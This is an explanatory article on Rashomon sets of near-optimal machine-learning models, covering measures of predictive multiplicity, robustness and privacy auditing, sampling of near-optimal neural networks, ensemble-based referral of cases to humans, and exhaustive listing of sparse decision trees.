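# Auditing sets of near-optimal models for robustness and privacy

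## What a set of near-optimal models is and what an audit of it checks

A lender trains two models on the same records of past loans. Each correctly predicts repayment or default for 80 of every 100 people in a test, so the lender has no reason to prefer either on accuracy. But for one applicant, the first model predicts repayment and the second predicts default, so whether this person gets a loan depends on which model the lender deploys.

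A *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models that perform about as well as the best one. When models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same person, this is called *predictive multiplicity*. The models can also differ in robustness (which slightly altered inputs cause them to make errors) and privacy (how much information about the people in the training data can be learned from them). An audit is a structured check of such properties by a regulator, an outside firm or the developer's own staff, and it usually covers the one model in use. A set-level audit examines many near-optimal models together.

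### The definition

The definition needs a class of models F and an objective, a number that training tries to make small. F might be all decision trees up to a certain depth, where a decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions whose end points, the leaves, each carry a prediction. The objective consists of a loss, such as the share of wrong predictions on the training data, and often a penalty for complexity. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write f̂ for the model with the lowest objective and define the set as

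R(ε) = { f in F : objective(f) ≤ objective(f̂) + ε }

The tolerance ε is how much worse than the best model a member may be, typically a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3%. The penalty on leaves also affects which models are in the set. If each leaf adds 0.01 to the score, a tree with five leaves and 20% errors has the same score, 0.25, as a tree with four leaves and 21% errors. Even a small ε can admit many models. With ε = 0.01, Hsu and colleagues counted about 300,000 trees for loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO.

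This is the *empirical* Rashomon set, because the loss is computed on the data at hand. The *true* set applies the same condition to the expected loss over the whole population behind the data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) point out in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that nobody can explore the true set, because nobody observes that population. A model that is slightly worse on the training data may do better on next year's applicants. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, therefore recommend choosing ε large enough that the empirical set probably contains the model that will do best in deployment, for instance by resampling the data to see how much the error estimates vary.

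The tolerance above is additive, but other papers use a multiplicative one, set as a percentage of the best score. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) admits every model whose error lies within 15% of the best. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the best error was 0.200, so the limit was 0.230 and 16 models qualified. The phrase "within 5% of the best" is therefore ambiguous. If the best model has 80% accuracy, the maximum error could be 25% (adding five percentage points), 24% (allowing a loss of 5% of the accuracy) or 21% (adding 5% of the error). If an audit report doesn't state which convention it used, readers can't tell which models it covered.

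### From Breiman to current practice

The name comes from *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, in which the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described a "Rashomon Effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses to one crime tell incompatible stories. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations fit within 1.0% of the best while relying on different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He was concerned with explanation, because each equation implies that different variables matter. Marx and colleagues later shifted attention to the people who receive the predictions. *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review by Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), found 80 papers mainly about the subject. Only about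 24% of them dealt with topics, such as robustness and privacy, other than conflicting predictions or explanations.

Breiman's partial remedy was to average many models. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, doubts that this solves the problem. Averaging steadies the predictions, but when the models vary a lot under stress tests, such as tests on distorted images, the average can do worse than the best single model.

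A developer can end up with a Rashomon set without looking for one. They may train the same network with several random seeds (the numbers that fix its starting weights), sweep over hyperparameters (settings that are not learned during training, such as tree depth), or try the model with and without a certain feature. Each of these produces several models with similar scores. Ganesh and colleagues sort such choices by how much the developer knows about their effect. Adding a fairness constraint is intentional, using a popular architecture is conventional, and picking a seed is arbitrary, though most real choices are a mixture.

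The software packages AutoGluon and H2O automatically train and rank many models, then give the user the best one. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. AutoGluon produced larger near-optimal sets whose members mostly agreed, while H2O's sets were smaller and their members disagreed more. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much predictions depend on which one is chosen. However, the set sizes are not fully comparable, because memory errors led the researchers to cap H2O at 20 models.

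An auditor who builds a set by retraining also has to decide what to vary. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, made artificial data in which half of the cases were coin flips. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, varying only the settings and seeds, the trees made similar predictions even on the coin flips. When they instead trained 200 trees, each on its own random resample of the data, the trees came close to the true level of conflict. Varying only the seed can therefore make a set look far more unanimous than it is. Simple classes of model allow alternatives to retraining, which the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) divides into methods that list the near-optimal models and methods that find the extremes of the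 set without listing it.

### Three measures of disagreement

In this example with invented figures, three models estimate the risk of default for five people from a lender's test data. All five received loans, so we know whether they defaulted. The lender uses Model A and refuses a loan when the estimated risk is 50% or more.

| Person | Outcome | Model A (deployed) | Model B | Model C | Prediction range |
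|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repaid | 10%, lend | 15%, lend | 45%, lend | 10–45% |
| Ben | repaid | 60%, refuse | 35%, lend | 30%, lend | 30–60% |
| Chloe | defaulted | 70%, refuse | 45%, lend | 55%, refuse | 45–70% |
| Dev | repaid | 40%, lend | 20%, lend | 65%, refuse | 20–65% |
| Eva | defaulted | 90%, refuse | 80%, refuse | 85%, refuse | 80–90% |

Model A is wrong only about Ben, model B only about Chloe, and model C only about Dev. All three have 80% accuracy, and if no model in the class does better, all three belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0.

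*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one member of the set contradicts the deployed model. Here these are Ben, Chloe and Dev, so ambiguity is 60%. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that can change when the lender replaces the deployed model with one other member. Switching from A to B changes the decisions on Ben and Chloe, switching from A to C those on Ben and Dev, so discrepancy is 40%. Marx and colleagues, who introduced both measures, define them for n people and a deployed model f₀ as follows, where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

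ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over f in R(ε) of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over f in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-optimal model conflicts with the best model, and that model can vary from person to person. Discrepancy is the largest share of people on whom any single near-optimal model conflicts with the best one, so it can never exceed ambiguity. The two can differ widely. On a dataset about criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to study the COMPAS risk score, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one conflicted with it on over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that 1% tolerance conflicted with the best model.

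When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error plus ε. In the table, that limit is 2 × 20% + 0 = 40%, and the three models reach it because no two of them are wrong about the same person.

The third measure is the range from the lowest to the highest risk estimate that a person can receive from any model in the set. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) call this the *viable prediction range* in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*. It shows differences that the other two measures miss. Ana gets the loan under all three models, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge her very different rates at 10% and at 45%. In a similar example from the paper, two models make identical yes-or-no predictions and have nearly equal losses, yet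 estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. The range gives only the end points, and some values in between may not be attainable. Dev, for example, can receive only 20%, 40% or 65%.

### Attacks, privacy guarantees and access

Robustness audits look for *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The auditor sets a limit on the change, such as one altered answer on a loan form, and searches within that limit for a change that makes a correct prediction wrong. Attack transfer occurs when an adversarial example made against one model also makes another model err, in which case switching to the second model doesn't stop the attack.

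*Membership inference* is an attack that uses a model to infer whether a given record was in its training data. If the data cover only people who fell behind on a debt, membership alone is sensitive. The attack works because models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so a model with a small gap between training and test performance gives the attacker less information.

In *data reconstruction*, the attacker tries to rebuild the training records from the structure or outputs of one or more models. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt records are from the real ones, so a lower error means more leakage. An attacker who has rebuilt the records can also tell whether a given record was in the training data, which is why Hsu and colleagues treat reconstruction as a stronger attack than membership inference.

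*Differential privacy* is a guarantee about a training procedure and does not depend on any particular attack. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely change the probabilities of the procedure's possible outputs. In the basic version, with a privacy budget b, this change may not make any set of outputs more than e^b times as likely. That factor is about 1.1 for b = 0.1 and 2.7 for b = 1, so a smaller budget is stricter. Most papers write the budget as ε, which is also the symbol for the tolerance of a Rashomon set, but the two quantities are unrelated.

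How much of this an auditor can test depends on access. With *queries only*, the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. The auditor can then search for adversarial examples by trial and error and attempt some membership tests, but cannot examine the alternatives the developer did not choose. With the *model's internals*, such as its weights or the questions in its decision tree, the auditor can compute attacks directly. With *training data and code*, the auditor can explore the set itself by retraining, or by listing the near-optimal models if the model class is simple enough, and can check reconstructed records against the real ones. If the developer shares its saved candidate models but not the data, the auditor can compare the candidates but cannot check how the developer picked them.

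Auditors who can only query a model also face the problem that the company may change it after the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) describes the theory for this case. The theory uses a different set, the "prospect class", which contains all models that satisfy the auditing criteria, whether or not they are the most accurate available.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in access to essential services, to document for the authorities the systems' degrees of accuracy "for specific persons". They must also give this information "when appropriate" to the organisations that use the systems. Neither provision mentions other models, and the Act gives no rule for choosing the persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a *conflict ratio*, the share of near-optimal models whose prediction for a given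 person differs from the majority's. In the table, it is one third for Ben, Chloe and Dev and zero for Ana and Eva. The proposal is one possible reading of the Act, and no court has yet tested it.

### Why examine models that nobody uses

Hsu and colleagues call the Rashomon set "the natural policy object". They argue that institutions already produce it during development, and that regulators, auditors or internal teams may query its members, compare them or publish some of them. Some properties also exist only at the level of the set. If an attack succeeds against the deployed model, an institution with a varied set can switch to a member that the attack does not fool, an ability they call *reactive robustness*. But several models that each reveal little about the training data can reveal much more together. Hsu and colleagues conclude that institutions should keep a varied set in-house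 and release few of its members. Lenders also have a legal reason to look at alternatives, since one of them may discriminate less.

One objection to auditing the whole set is that only one model is used to make decisions about people. Ben's loan refusal came from model A, and A's weak points are the ones an attacker can exploit. The other models stay on the developer's disk and can leak information only if someone obtains them.

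Frohnapfel and colleagues give a reason to examine the whole set when models make decisions about individuals. If equally accurate models disagree about a person, the data and the accuracy criterion did not determine the deployed model's prediction for that person, and an arbitrary choice did. The organisation using the system can then send the case to a human. For robustness and privacy, the reason is weaker and depends on circumstances. The set matters if the institution will replace its model, through routine retraining or after an attack, or if outsiders get access to more than one model. Otherwise, the audit should test the deployed model, because a safer alternative does not protect anyone unless the institution deploys it.

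### Every member, some member or the average

An auditor can ask whether a property holds for every model in the set, for at least one, or on average. Suppose the standard is that a model may refuse at most 25% of the people who would have repaid, who in the table are Ana, Ben and Dev. Models A and C each refuse one of the three, or 33%, and model B refuses none. The set therefore fails if every model must meet the standard, but passes if one model is enough. It also passes on average, with a mean refusal rate of 22%, even though two of its three models fail. If the limit were 20%, the set would fail on average too, but B would still pass.

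The right question depends on what the institution wants to claim. If a lender promises that a property will hold whichever near-optimal model it uses, every model in the set must have that property. For reactive robustness, one model with the property is enough, provided that the lender can find it. The average over the set describes what to expect if the model is chosen at random.

Each answer also requires different evidence. One counterexample refutes "every" and one example proves "some", but a sample of models cannot establish that every member of the set has a property, or that none does. An average can be estimated from a sample, but it depends on how the models are counted. For example, if the table included a fourth model that used different questions from B but made the same predictions, the average refusal rate would drop from 22% to 17%, while the other two answers would stay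 the same.

Pairs of near-optimal models can agree about most people even when the full set disagrees about many of them. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models gave the same prediction for 91% of the people, but for about 30% of the people at least one of the 78 models contradicted the others. Most of these people were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

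The 91% is somewhat reassuring, since three models could agree only 60% of the time on average, as those in the table do. But it comes from a pool in which Singh and Castillo kept only models with similar error rates across groups, and required that signs of rehabilitation never raise the score. They did not list the full Rashomon set, and adding models to the pool could raise the 30% but not lower it.

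The proposed remedy is to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. On the test data, this wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single models of the same type trained for accuracy alone. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single models.

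## Retrained neural networks with equal test scores and unequal robustness

A large neural network has millions of weights, and nobody can list all the settings that perform nearly as well as the best one. Most evidence about the Rashomon sets of such networks therefore comes from training the same network several times and comparing the results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

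### Stress tests on copies that differ only in the seed

The researchers first chose a *stress test*, which measures something ordinary test accuracy does not, such as accuracy on blurred photographs or on patients with a particular skin type. They then trained several copies of a network on the same data, changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies had almost the same ordinary test score. Finally, they ran the stress test on every copy and compared how much the stress-test results varied with how much the ordinary scores did.

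The spread among copies shows whether choosing a different one could help. If all copies lose the same amount of accuracy on blurred photographs, the training data probably differ too much from the new conditions, and another copy would do no better. If some copies lose far more than others, the training data did not determine this behaviour, so it depended on the seed.

For the vision example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. One group of stress tests applied artificial damage to the ImageNet test photographs at the highest of five strengths. Another used ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy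 and, after the ± sign, its standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

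For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The copies differ little on images with changed brightness, so an auditor who ran only that test would have missed the large spread on pixelated images. The larger network is more accurate on every test, but its copies differ more than those of ResNet-50 when the contrast changes.

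The copies' ordinary test scores correlated only weakly with their performance on damaged images, so a developer cannot use those scores to pick the copy that will handle damage best. Performance on one type of damage was also weakly correlated with performance on another. The copy that does best on pixelated images may not do well on blurred ones.

The copies also label individual images differently. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet images. This share is called the prediction distance between two models.

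D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model on retinal photographs from the United States and India to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They then tested the copies on an ordinary test set and on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Small samples vary more by chance, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set. The researchers tested whether sample size could explain the difference and found this unlikely (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

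The risk estimates from two of the ten copies matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for each of the four familiar cameras, but they differed markedly in how well they matched it for the fifth. A clinic that bought the fifth type of camera could therefore get more or less trustworthy estimates depending on an arbitrarily chosen seed.

A similar test on ten copies of a model for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall. Two types stood out, but chance could easily explain the variation for one (p = 0.29) and was a less likely explanation for the other (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

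These experiments do not show how well the copies would withstand adversarial examples, or whether attacks would transfer between them. They tested blur and unfamiliar cameras, which arise by accident, whereas an attacker searches for the most harmful change. The experiments probably also understate the variation among near-optimal networks, because the copies shared their training data and settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues' decision trees disagreed far more once each had its own resample of the data, and networks might too.

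### What later work added

A year later, D'Amour wrote that he and his co-authors suspected many successful applications have much larger Rashomon sets, because developers can vary far more than the random seed. Later studies support the basic finding in other settings and have begun to test remedies.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted whether 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer would survive ten years. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer stage worsens and all else stays the same. A neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on the same data both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers then asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and trained the boosted-tree model with their answers as constraints. The constrained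 model followed the rules without losing performance.

This supports a suggestion by D'Amour and colleagues that developers can require sensible behaviour without giving up accuracy. The constraint removes members of the Rashomon set that behave badly and leaves others that are just as accurate. But it removes only the bad behaviour that someone thought to rule out, so a rule about cancer stage doesn't exclude models that fail with an unfamiliar camera.

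### Five ways to sample a set

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* that a program can list every near-optimal model when the models are small decision trees. For neural networks and large boosted models, an auditor can only examine a sample of the near-optimal models.

The most common method, according to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), is *retraining*. The auditor trains a new model from a different random start, keeps it if its performance is within the tolerance, and repeats this until the sample is large enough. Every attempt requires a full training run. If a run takes a day and four out of five models pass, a sample of 100 takes 125 days of computing. Even after many repetitions, the sample may still miss near-optimal models that the training procedure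 rarely produces.

Which retrained models pass also depends on whose data they are tested on. Heilmann and colleagues study federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together without pooling their records. A model can be within the tolerance on average across the hospitals but outside it at one of them, so an audit based on the average can approve a model that performs badly for that hospital's patients.

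*Adversarial weight perturbation* searches directly for models that change a particular prediction. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, start from one trained network and choose one person and one possible answer. They adjust the weights slightly in the direction that raises the network's score for that answer, recompute the loss on the dataset, and repeat until the loss reaches a limit of ε above its starting value. The last step may cross this limit, so an auditor should keep the weights from the step before. Repeating the search for each possible answer shows how far the person's prediction can move. One of the people they single out in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, a 49-year-old with two prior counts, has a score that ranges from 0.27 to 0.89.

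This precision takes a lot of computation. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* that a dataset with n people and c possible answers requires n × c searches, or 2,000 searches for 1,000 loan applicants and two outcomes. Each search also stays close to the original network, so it can miss a near-optimal network with very different weights. The method builds a special model for each person, so it can prove that a conflicting model exists without showing that ordinary training would produce it.

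Hsu, Li and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, based on *dropout*, the random removal of some of a network's neurons. The auditor applies dropout, measures the loss of the thinned network and keeps it if the loss is within the tolerance. If the auditor starts from a trained network, each attempt needs only a pass over the data, and every thinned network gives predictions for everyone at once. But all the sampled models are incomplete copies of the same original network. They hardly differ from it if the auditor removes few neurons, and few of them stay within the tolerance if the auditor removes many.

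For gradient boosting, Heilmann and colleagues name *RashomonGB* as an alternative to retraining. A boosted model consists of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The auditor can prepare several alternative trees at each stage and build models by taking one from each. With three alternatives at each of ten stages, 30 trees yield 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. This number overstates the variety, because two randomly chosen combinations share on average a third of their trees. The auditor also has to check the loss of each combination, since a tree that corrects the errors of one set of earlier trees may not correct those of another.

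The fifth method searches for models that rely on different features. Li, Barnard and Deng described its steps in a 2024 preprint, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, and presented the method in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (2026). The auditor leaves a reference model unchanged and alters one feature of its input, for example by rescaling or shifting everyone's income. The auditor increases the alteration step by step, counts the model with each alteration as a new member of the set while the loss stays within the tolerance, and repeats this for every other feature. The method requires no training and works with any type of reference model. It found a range of feature importance at least as wide as exhaustive methods did, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

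This is a poor sample for a robustness audit because every member contains the same reference model. An attacker who has found an input that fools the reference model can often undo the rescaling and fool the variant too. The method was designed to show how much explanations can differ, and it does, but it does not provide independent models to switch to after an attack.

### Why a sample understates disagreement

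Ambiguity, discrepancy and the width of a prediction range all depend on the most extreme models in the set, so a sample of models that truly belong to it gives only a lower bound on each. In the example of the three loan models, an auditor who had found only A and B would report an ambiguity of 40%, and finding C would raise it to 60%.

A lower bound can prove that different models give an applicant different decisions, but it can't prove that all models give the same one. Even if every sampled model gives the same decision, a model outside the sample may give a different one.

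The auditor can check whether ambiguity still rises as the sample grows. If it levels off, the sampler may have stopped finding new kinds of model even though the set contains more. Combining models from several samplers helps, because the combined sample gives a lower bound at least as high as that from any one sampler. But a sample can overestimate or underestimate an average, such as the mean prediction distance between pairs of models, depending on which models the sampler tends to produce.

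### Using an ensemble to send cases to a human

An institution can also use a sampled set to decide which predictions a human should check. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested this on language models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further for one task. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise positive film reviews or to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. They fine-tuned T0 on table rows rewritten as text to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer would take out a term deposit.

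For each model-task pair, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned many versions with different seeds and kept 100 whose error was at most three percentage points above the lowest (ε = 0.03). They used these 100 models as a stand-in for the Rashomon set. They then drew 500 ensembles of each size (1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models) from this pool and averaged the predictions within each ensemble.

Their consistency score for a case x combines two quantities:

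score(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|

The first is the *ensemble margin*, the distance between the ensemble's average probability f̄(x) and the 50% threshold. The second is the *local variability*, the average change in a model fₖ's prediction when the case is altered slightly into vⱼ, taken over all models in the ensemble and all altered versions. For text, the researchers alter a case by adding a small amount of random noise to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

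In the loan example, the three models put Ben's risk of default at 60%, 35% and 30%. The average is about 42%, so his margin is 0.08. Eva's estimates average 85%, so her margin is 0.35. If small alterations shift the predictions by three percentage points on average, Ben scores 0.05 and Eva 0.32. With a threshold of 0.20, the system would decide Eva's case itself and send Ben's to a human.

Banerjee and colleagues send a case to a human if its score is below a threshold. They use held-out data to choose the highest threshold they tested that keeps the share of cases humans review within the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points. For the smaller ensembles, a case can score up to 0.01 below the threshold and still count as consistent.

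The rule can fail by accepting a wrong prediction or by sending a correct one to a human. Each entry in the table gives the share of all cases in which the rule accepted a wrong prediction and, after the slash, the share it sent to a human. These shares are calculated from the outcomes that Banerjee and colleagues report.

| Task and model | 1 model | 10 models | All 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
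| Same meaning, BERT | 6.8% / 21% | 2.9% / 31% | 1.7% / 38% |
| Same meaning, RoBERTa | 6.1% / 16% | 3.2% / 22% | 2.7% / 26% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 3.2% / 15% | 2.1% / 19% | 1.3% / 24% |
| Term deposit, T0 | 10.2% / 24% | 8.2% / 26% | 5.4% / 36% |
| Income, T0 | 8.6% / 25% | 6.6% / 28% | 5.0% / 35% |

In the first row, the test set had 408 pairs of sentences. Moving from one model to ten cut the missed errors from about 28 to 12 and raised the number of human reviews from about 84 to 125. Three models achieved most of this reduction, bringing missed errors down to 3.6% of cases. Part of the difference between ten models and 100 probably comes from the slack, which applied only to the smaller ensembles.

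The comparison uses the same threshold for every ensemble size, which makes the benefit of extra models hard to isolate. A single model with a stricter threshold would also send more cases to humans and miss fewer errors. Showing what the extra models contribute would require comparing ensembles of different sizes that send the same number of cases to humans.

The score also cannot detect errors that the models share. On the term-deposit task, the average prediction of all 100 models was wrong in about 19% of cases, and the rule let 29% of these errors through because the models confidently agreed on the wrong answer.

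Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score of a small ensemble approaches that of the whole set as the numbers of models and altered versions grow. The proof assumes that small alterations change predictions only slightly and that no member's prediction for the case is far from the average, so it does not cover the most disputed cases. The guarantee is also weak for small ensembles. If predictions differ from the average by up to five percentage points and the auditor accepts a slack of 0.01, the formula guarantees nothing for ten models and requires at least 740 for 95% certainty. The support for using ensembles of about ten models therefore comes from the experiments.

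Those experiments measure how closely ten models reproduce the average of 100 models that differ only in their seeds. They do not show that ten models are enough to find the most extreme members of the Rashomon set. A high score under random noise also does not prove robustness to attack, because an attacker looks for the most harmful change, which random noise rarely produces.

### Whether one model can stand in for the set

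Fine-tuning 100 models takes a lot of computation. In 2025, Hamman and colleagues proposed a score that needs only one fine-tuned model, for language models that work on tables. The score takes the model's confidence in its answer on slightly altered inputs and subtracts the local variability in that confidence. The idea is that if a model stays confident on inputs close to a given case, other fine-tuned versions will probably give the same answer.

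Banerjee and colleagues dispute that one model is enough. For each case, they measured how often pairs of models in their pool of 100 disagreed. They then tested how well different scores ranked the cases by this disagreement, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On film reviews with BERT, the score by Hamman and colleagues reached 0.24 with one model, while the score by Banerjee and colleagues reached 0.69 with one model and 0.76 with ten. On the term-deposit task, the corresponding figures were 0.07, 0.79 and 0.86.

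Most of the gap has little to do with the number of models, since the new score does far better than the old one even when both use a single model. This is probably because the comparison computes the older score from the probability of one fixed answer, such as "positive review", so a model that firmly and stably predicts "negative" gets a low score. Hamman and colleagues used the probability of whichever answer the model predicts, as Banerjee and colleagues themselves note.

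With two possible answers, that probability equals one half plus the margin. The original score should therefore rank cases almost exactly as another score in the comparison does, the average margin over the altered inputs. With one model, the average margin had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 across the six pairings of model and task. The main score of Banerjee and colleagues had correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 with one model and 0.73 to 0.89 with ten.

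A single model can thus rank cases fairly well by how open they are to dispute, and an ensemble of ten can rank them better. But the ranking does not show how many people would receive a different decision from another near-optimal model. To find that out, or to have a replacement ready after an attack, the institution needs the other models.

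## Listing every near-optimal decision tree

For small decision trees, a program can list the whole Rashomon set. An auditor can then check whether a property holds for every member, which isn't possible with only a sample of neural networks.

A list is possible because the number of trees is finite. A network's weights can take any value in a continuous range, but a small tree consists of a few questions from a fixed list. It either stops at once with a prediction or asks one of p yes-or-no questions and continues with a smaller tree on each side, which can use the other p − 1 questions. The number of trees with at most d questions in a row is therefore

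T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1

With 20 questions, there are 8,001 trees of depth 2 or less, about 940 million of depth 3 or less, and about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ of depth 4 or less. No computer can check that many one by one, but the structure of trees makes most of that work unnecessary. Once the first question divides the records into two groups, the best way to continue in one group does not depend on the other, and the tree's total error is the sum of the errors in the two groups. A program can therefore solve each group once and reuse the answer in every tree that contains it.

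The penalty on leaves removes most of the remaining trees. Each extra leaf must correct enough errors to offset its penalty, so large trees soon fall outside the tolerance. Trees with few leaves are called *sparse*, and they are one of the few model classes for which anyone has listed every near-optimal model.

### How TreeFARMS builds the list

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole set for real datasets. It needs binary features, so the user first turns a number such as income into yes-or-no questions like "is income below $30,000?". A tree's score is its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each leaf. An existing program, GOSDT, finds the lowest score, and the tolerance sets how far above it a tree in the set may score. TreeFARMS then searches again with this limit and discards a group of trees only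 if it can prove that they all exceed the limit.

An invented example with three features shows how such proofs work. A lender has records of 100 past loans:

| Missed a payment | High debt | New job | Repaid | Defaulted | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| yes | no | no | 8 | 2 | 2 |
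| yes | no | yes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Borrowers in the same row have the same features, so any tree gives them all the same prediction and is wrong about at least the smaller group. The last column counts these errors.

The formula gives 28 trees for three questions and a depth of at most 2. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, the best tree checks whether the borrower missed a payment and, if so, whether they have high debt. It predicts default only if both answers are yes. It makes 16 errors and has three leaves, so its score is 0.16 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.22. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a near-optimal tree can score at most 0.23.

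A tree might split on debt first and make a single prediction for all 45 borrowers with high debt. Of these, 24 repaid and 21 defaulted, so this leaf makes at least 21 errors. With the penalty for two leaves, the score is at least 0.25 even if the tree makes no other errors. The program can discard this tree and every tree that extends it by splitting only the low-debt side.

Counting the unavoidable errors makes the test stricter. Suppose a tree splits first on missed payments and predicts default for all 35 borrowers who missed one. It makes 14 errors on those borrowers, which comes to 0.18 with the penalty and is under the limit. But at least 7 errors are unavoidable among the other 65 borrowers. They raise the minimum to 0.25, so the program can discard this tree too, along with all its extensions.

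These are the eight trees in which every question affects a prediction, plus the tree that asks nothing, which counts as one of the eight:

| Questions, in order | Errors | Leaves | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predict "repaid" for all) | 28 | 1 | 0.30 | no |
| Missed payment | 21 | 2 | 0.25 | no |
| Missed payment, then high debt | 16 | 3 | 0.22 | yes |
| High debt, then missed payment | 16 | 3 | 0.22 | yes |
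| Missed payment, then new job | 17 | 3 | 0.23 | yes |
| New job, then missed payment | 17 | 3 | 0.23 | yes |
| High debt, then new job | 22 | 3 | 0.28 | no |
| New job, then high debt | 22 | 3 | 0.28 | no |

The set has four trees, but they form two pairs with identical predictions, because the order of the questions does not matter here. The number of trees therefore overstates how varied the set is. One pair predicts default for borrowers with a missed payment and high debt, and the other for those with a missed payment and a new job. The two pairs disagree about 13 of the 100 borrowers.

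### Storing millions of trees

TreeFARMS groups partial trees that cover the same records and have the same score, and it stores each group once instead of writing out every tree in full. Many partial trees have the same score because the number of possible scores is limited. For example, a dataset of 1,000 records allows at most 1,001 error counts.

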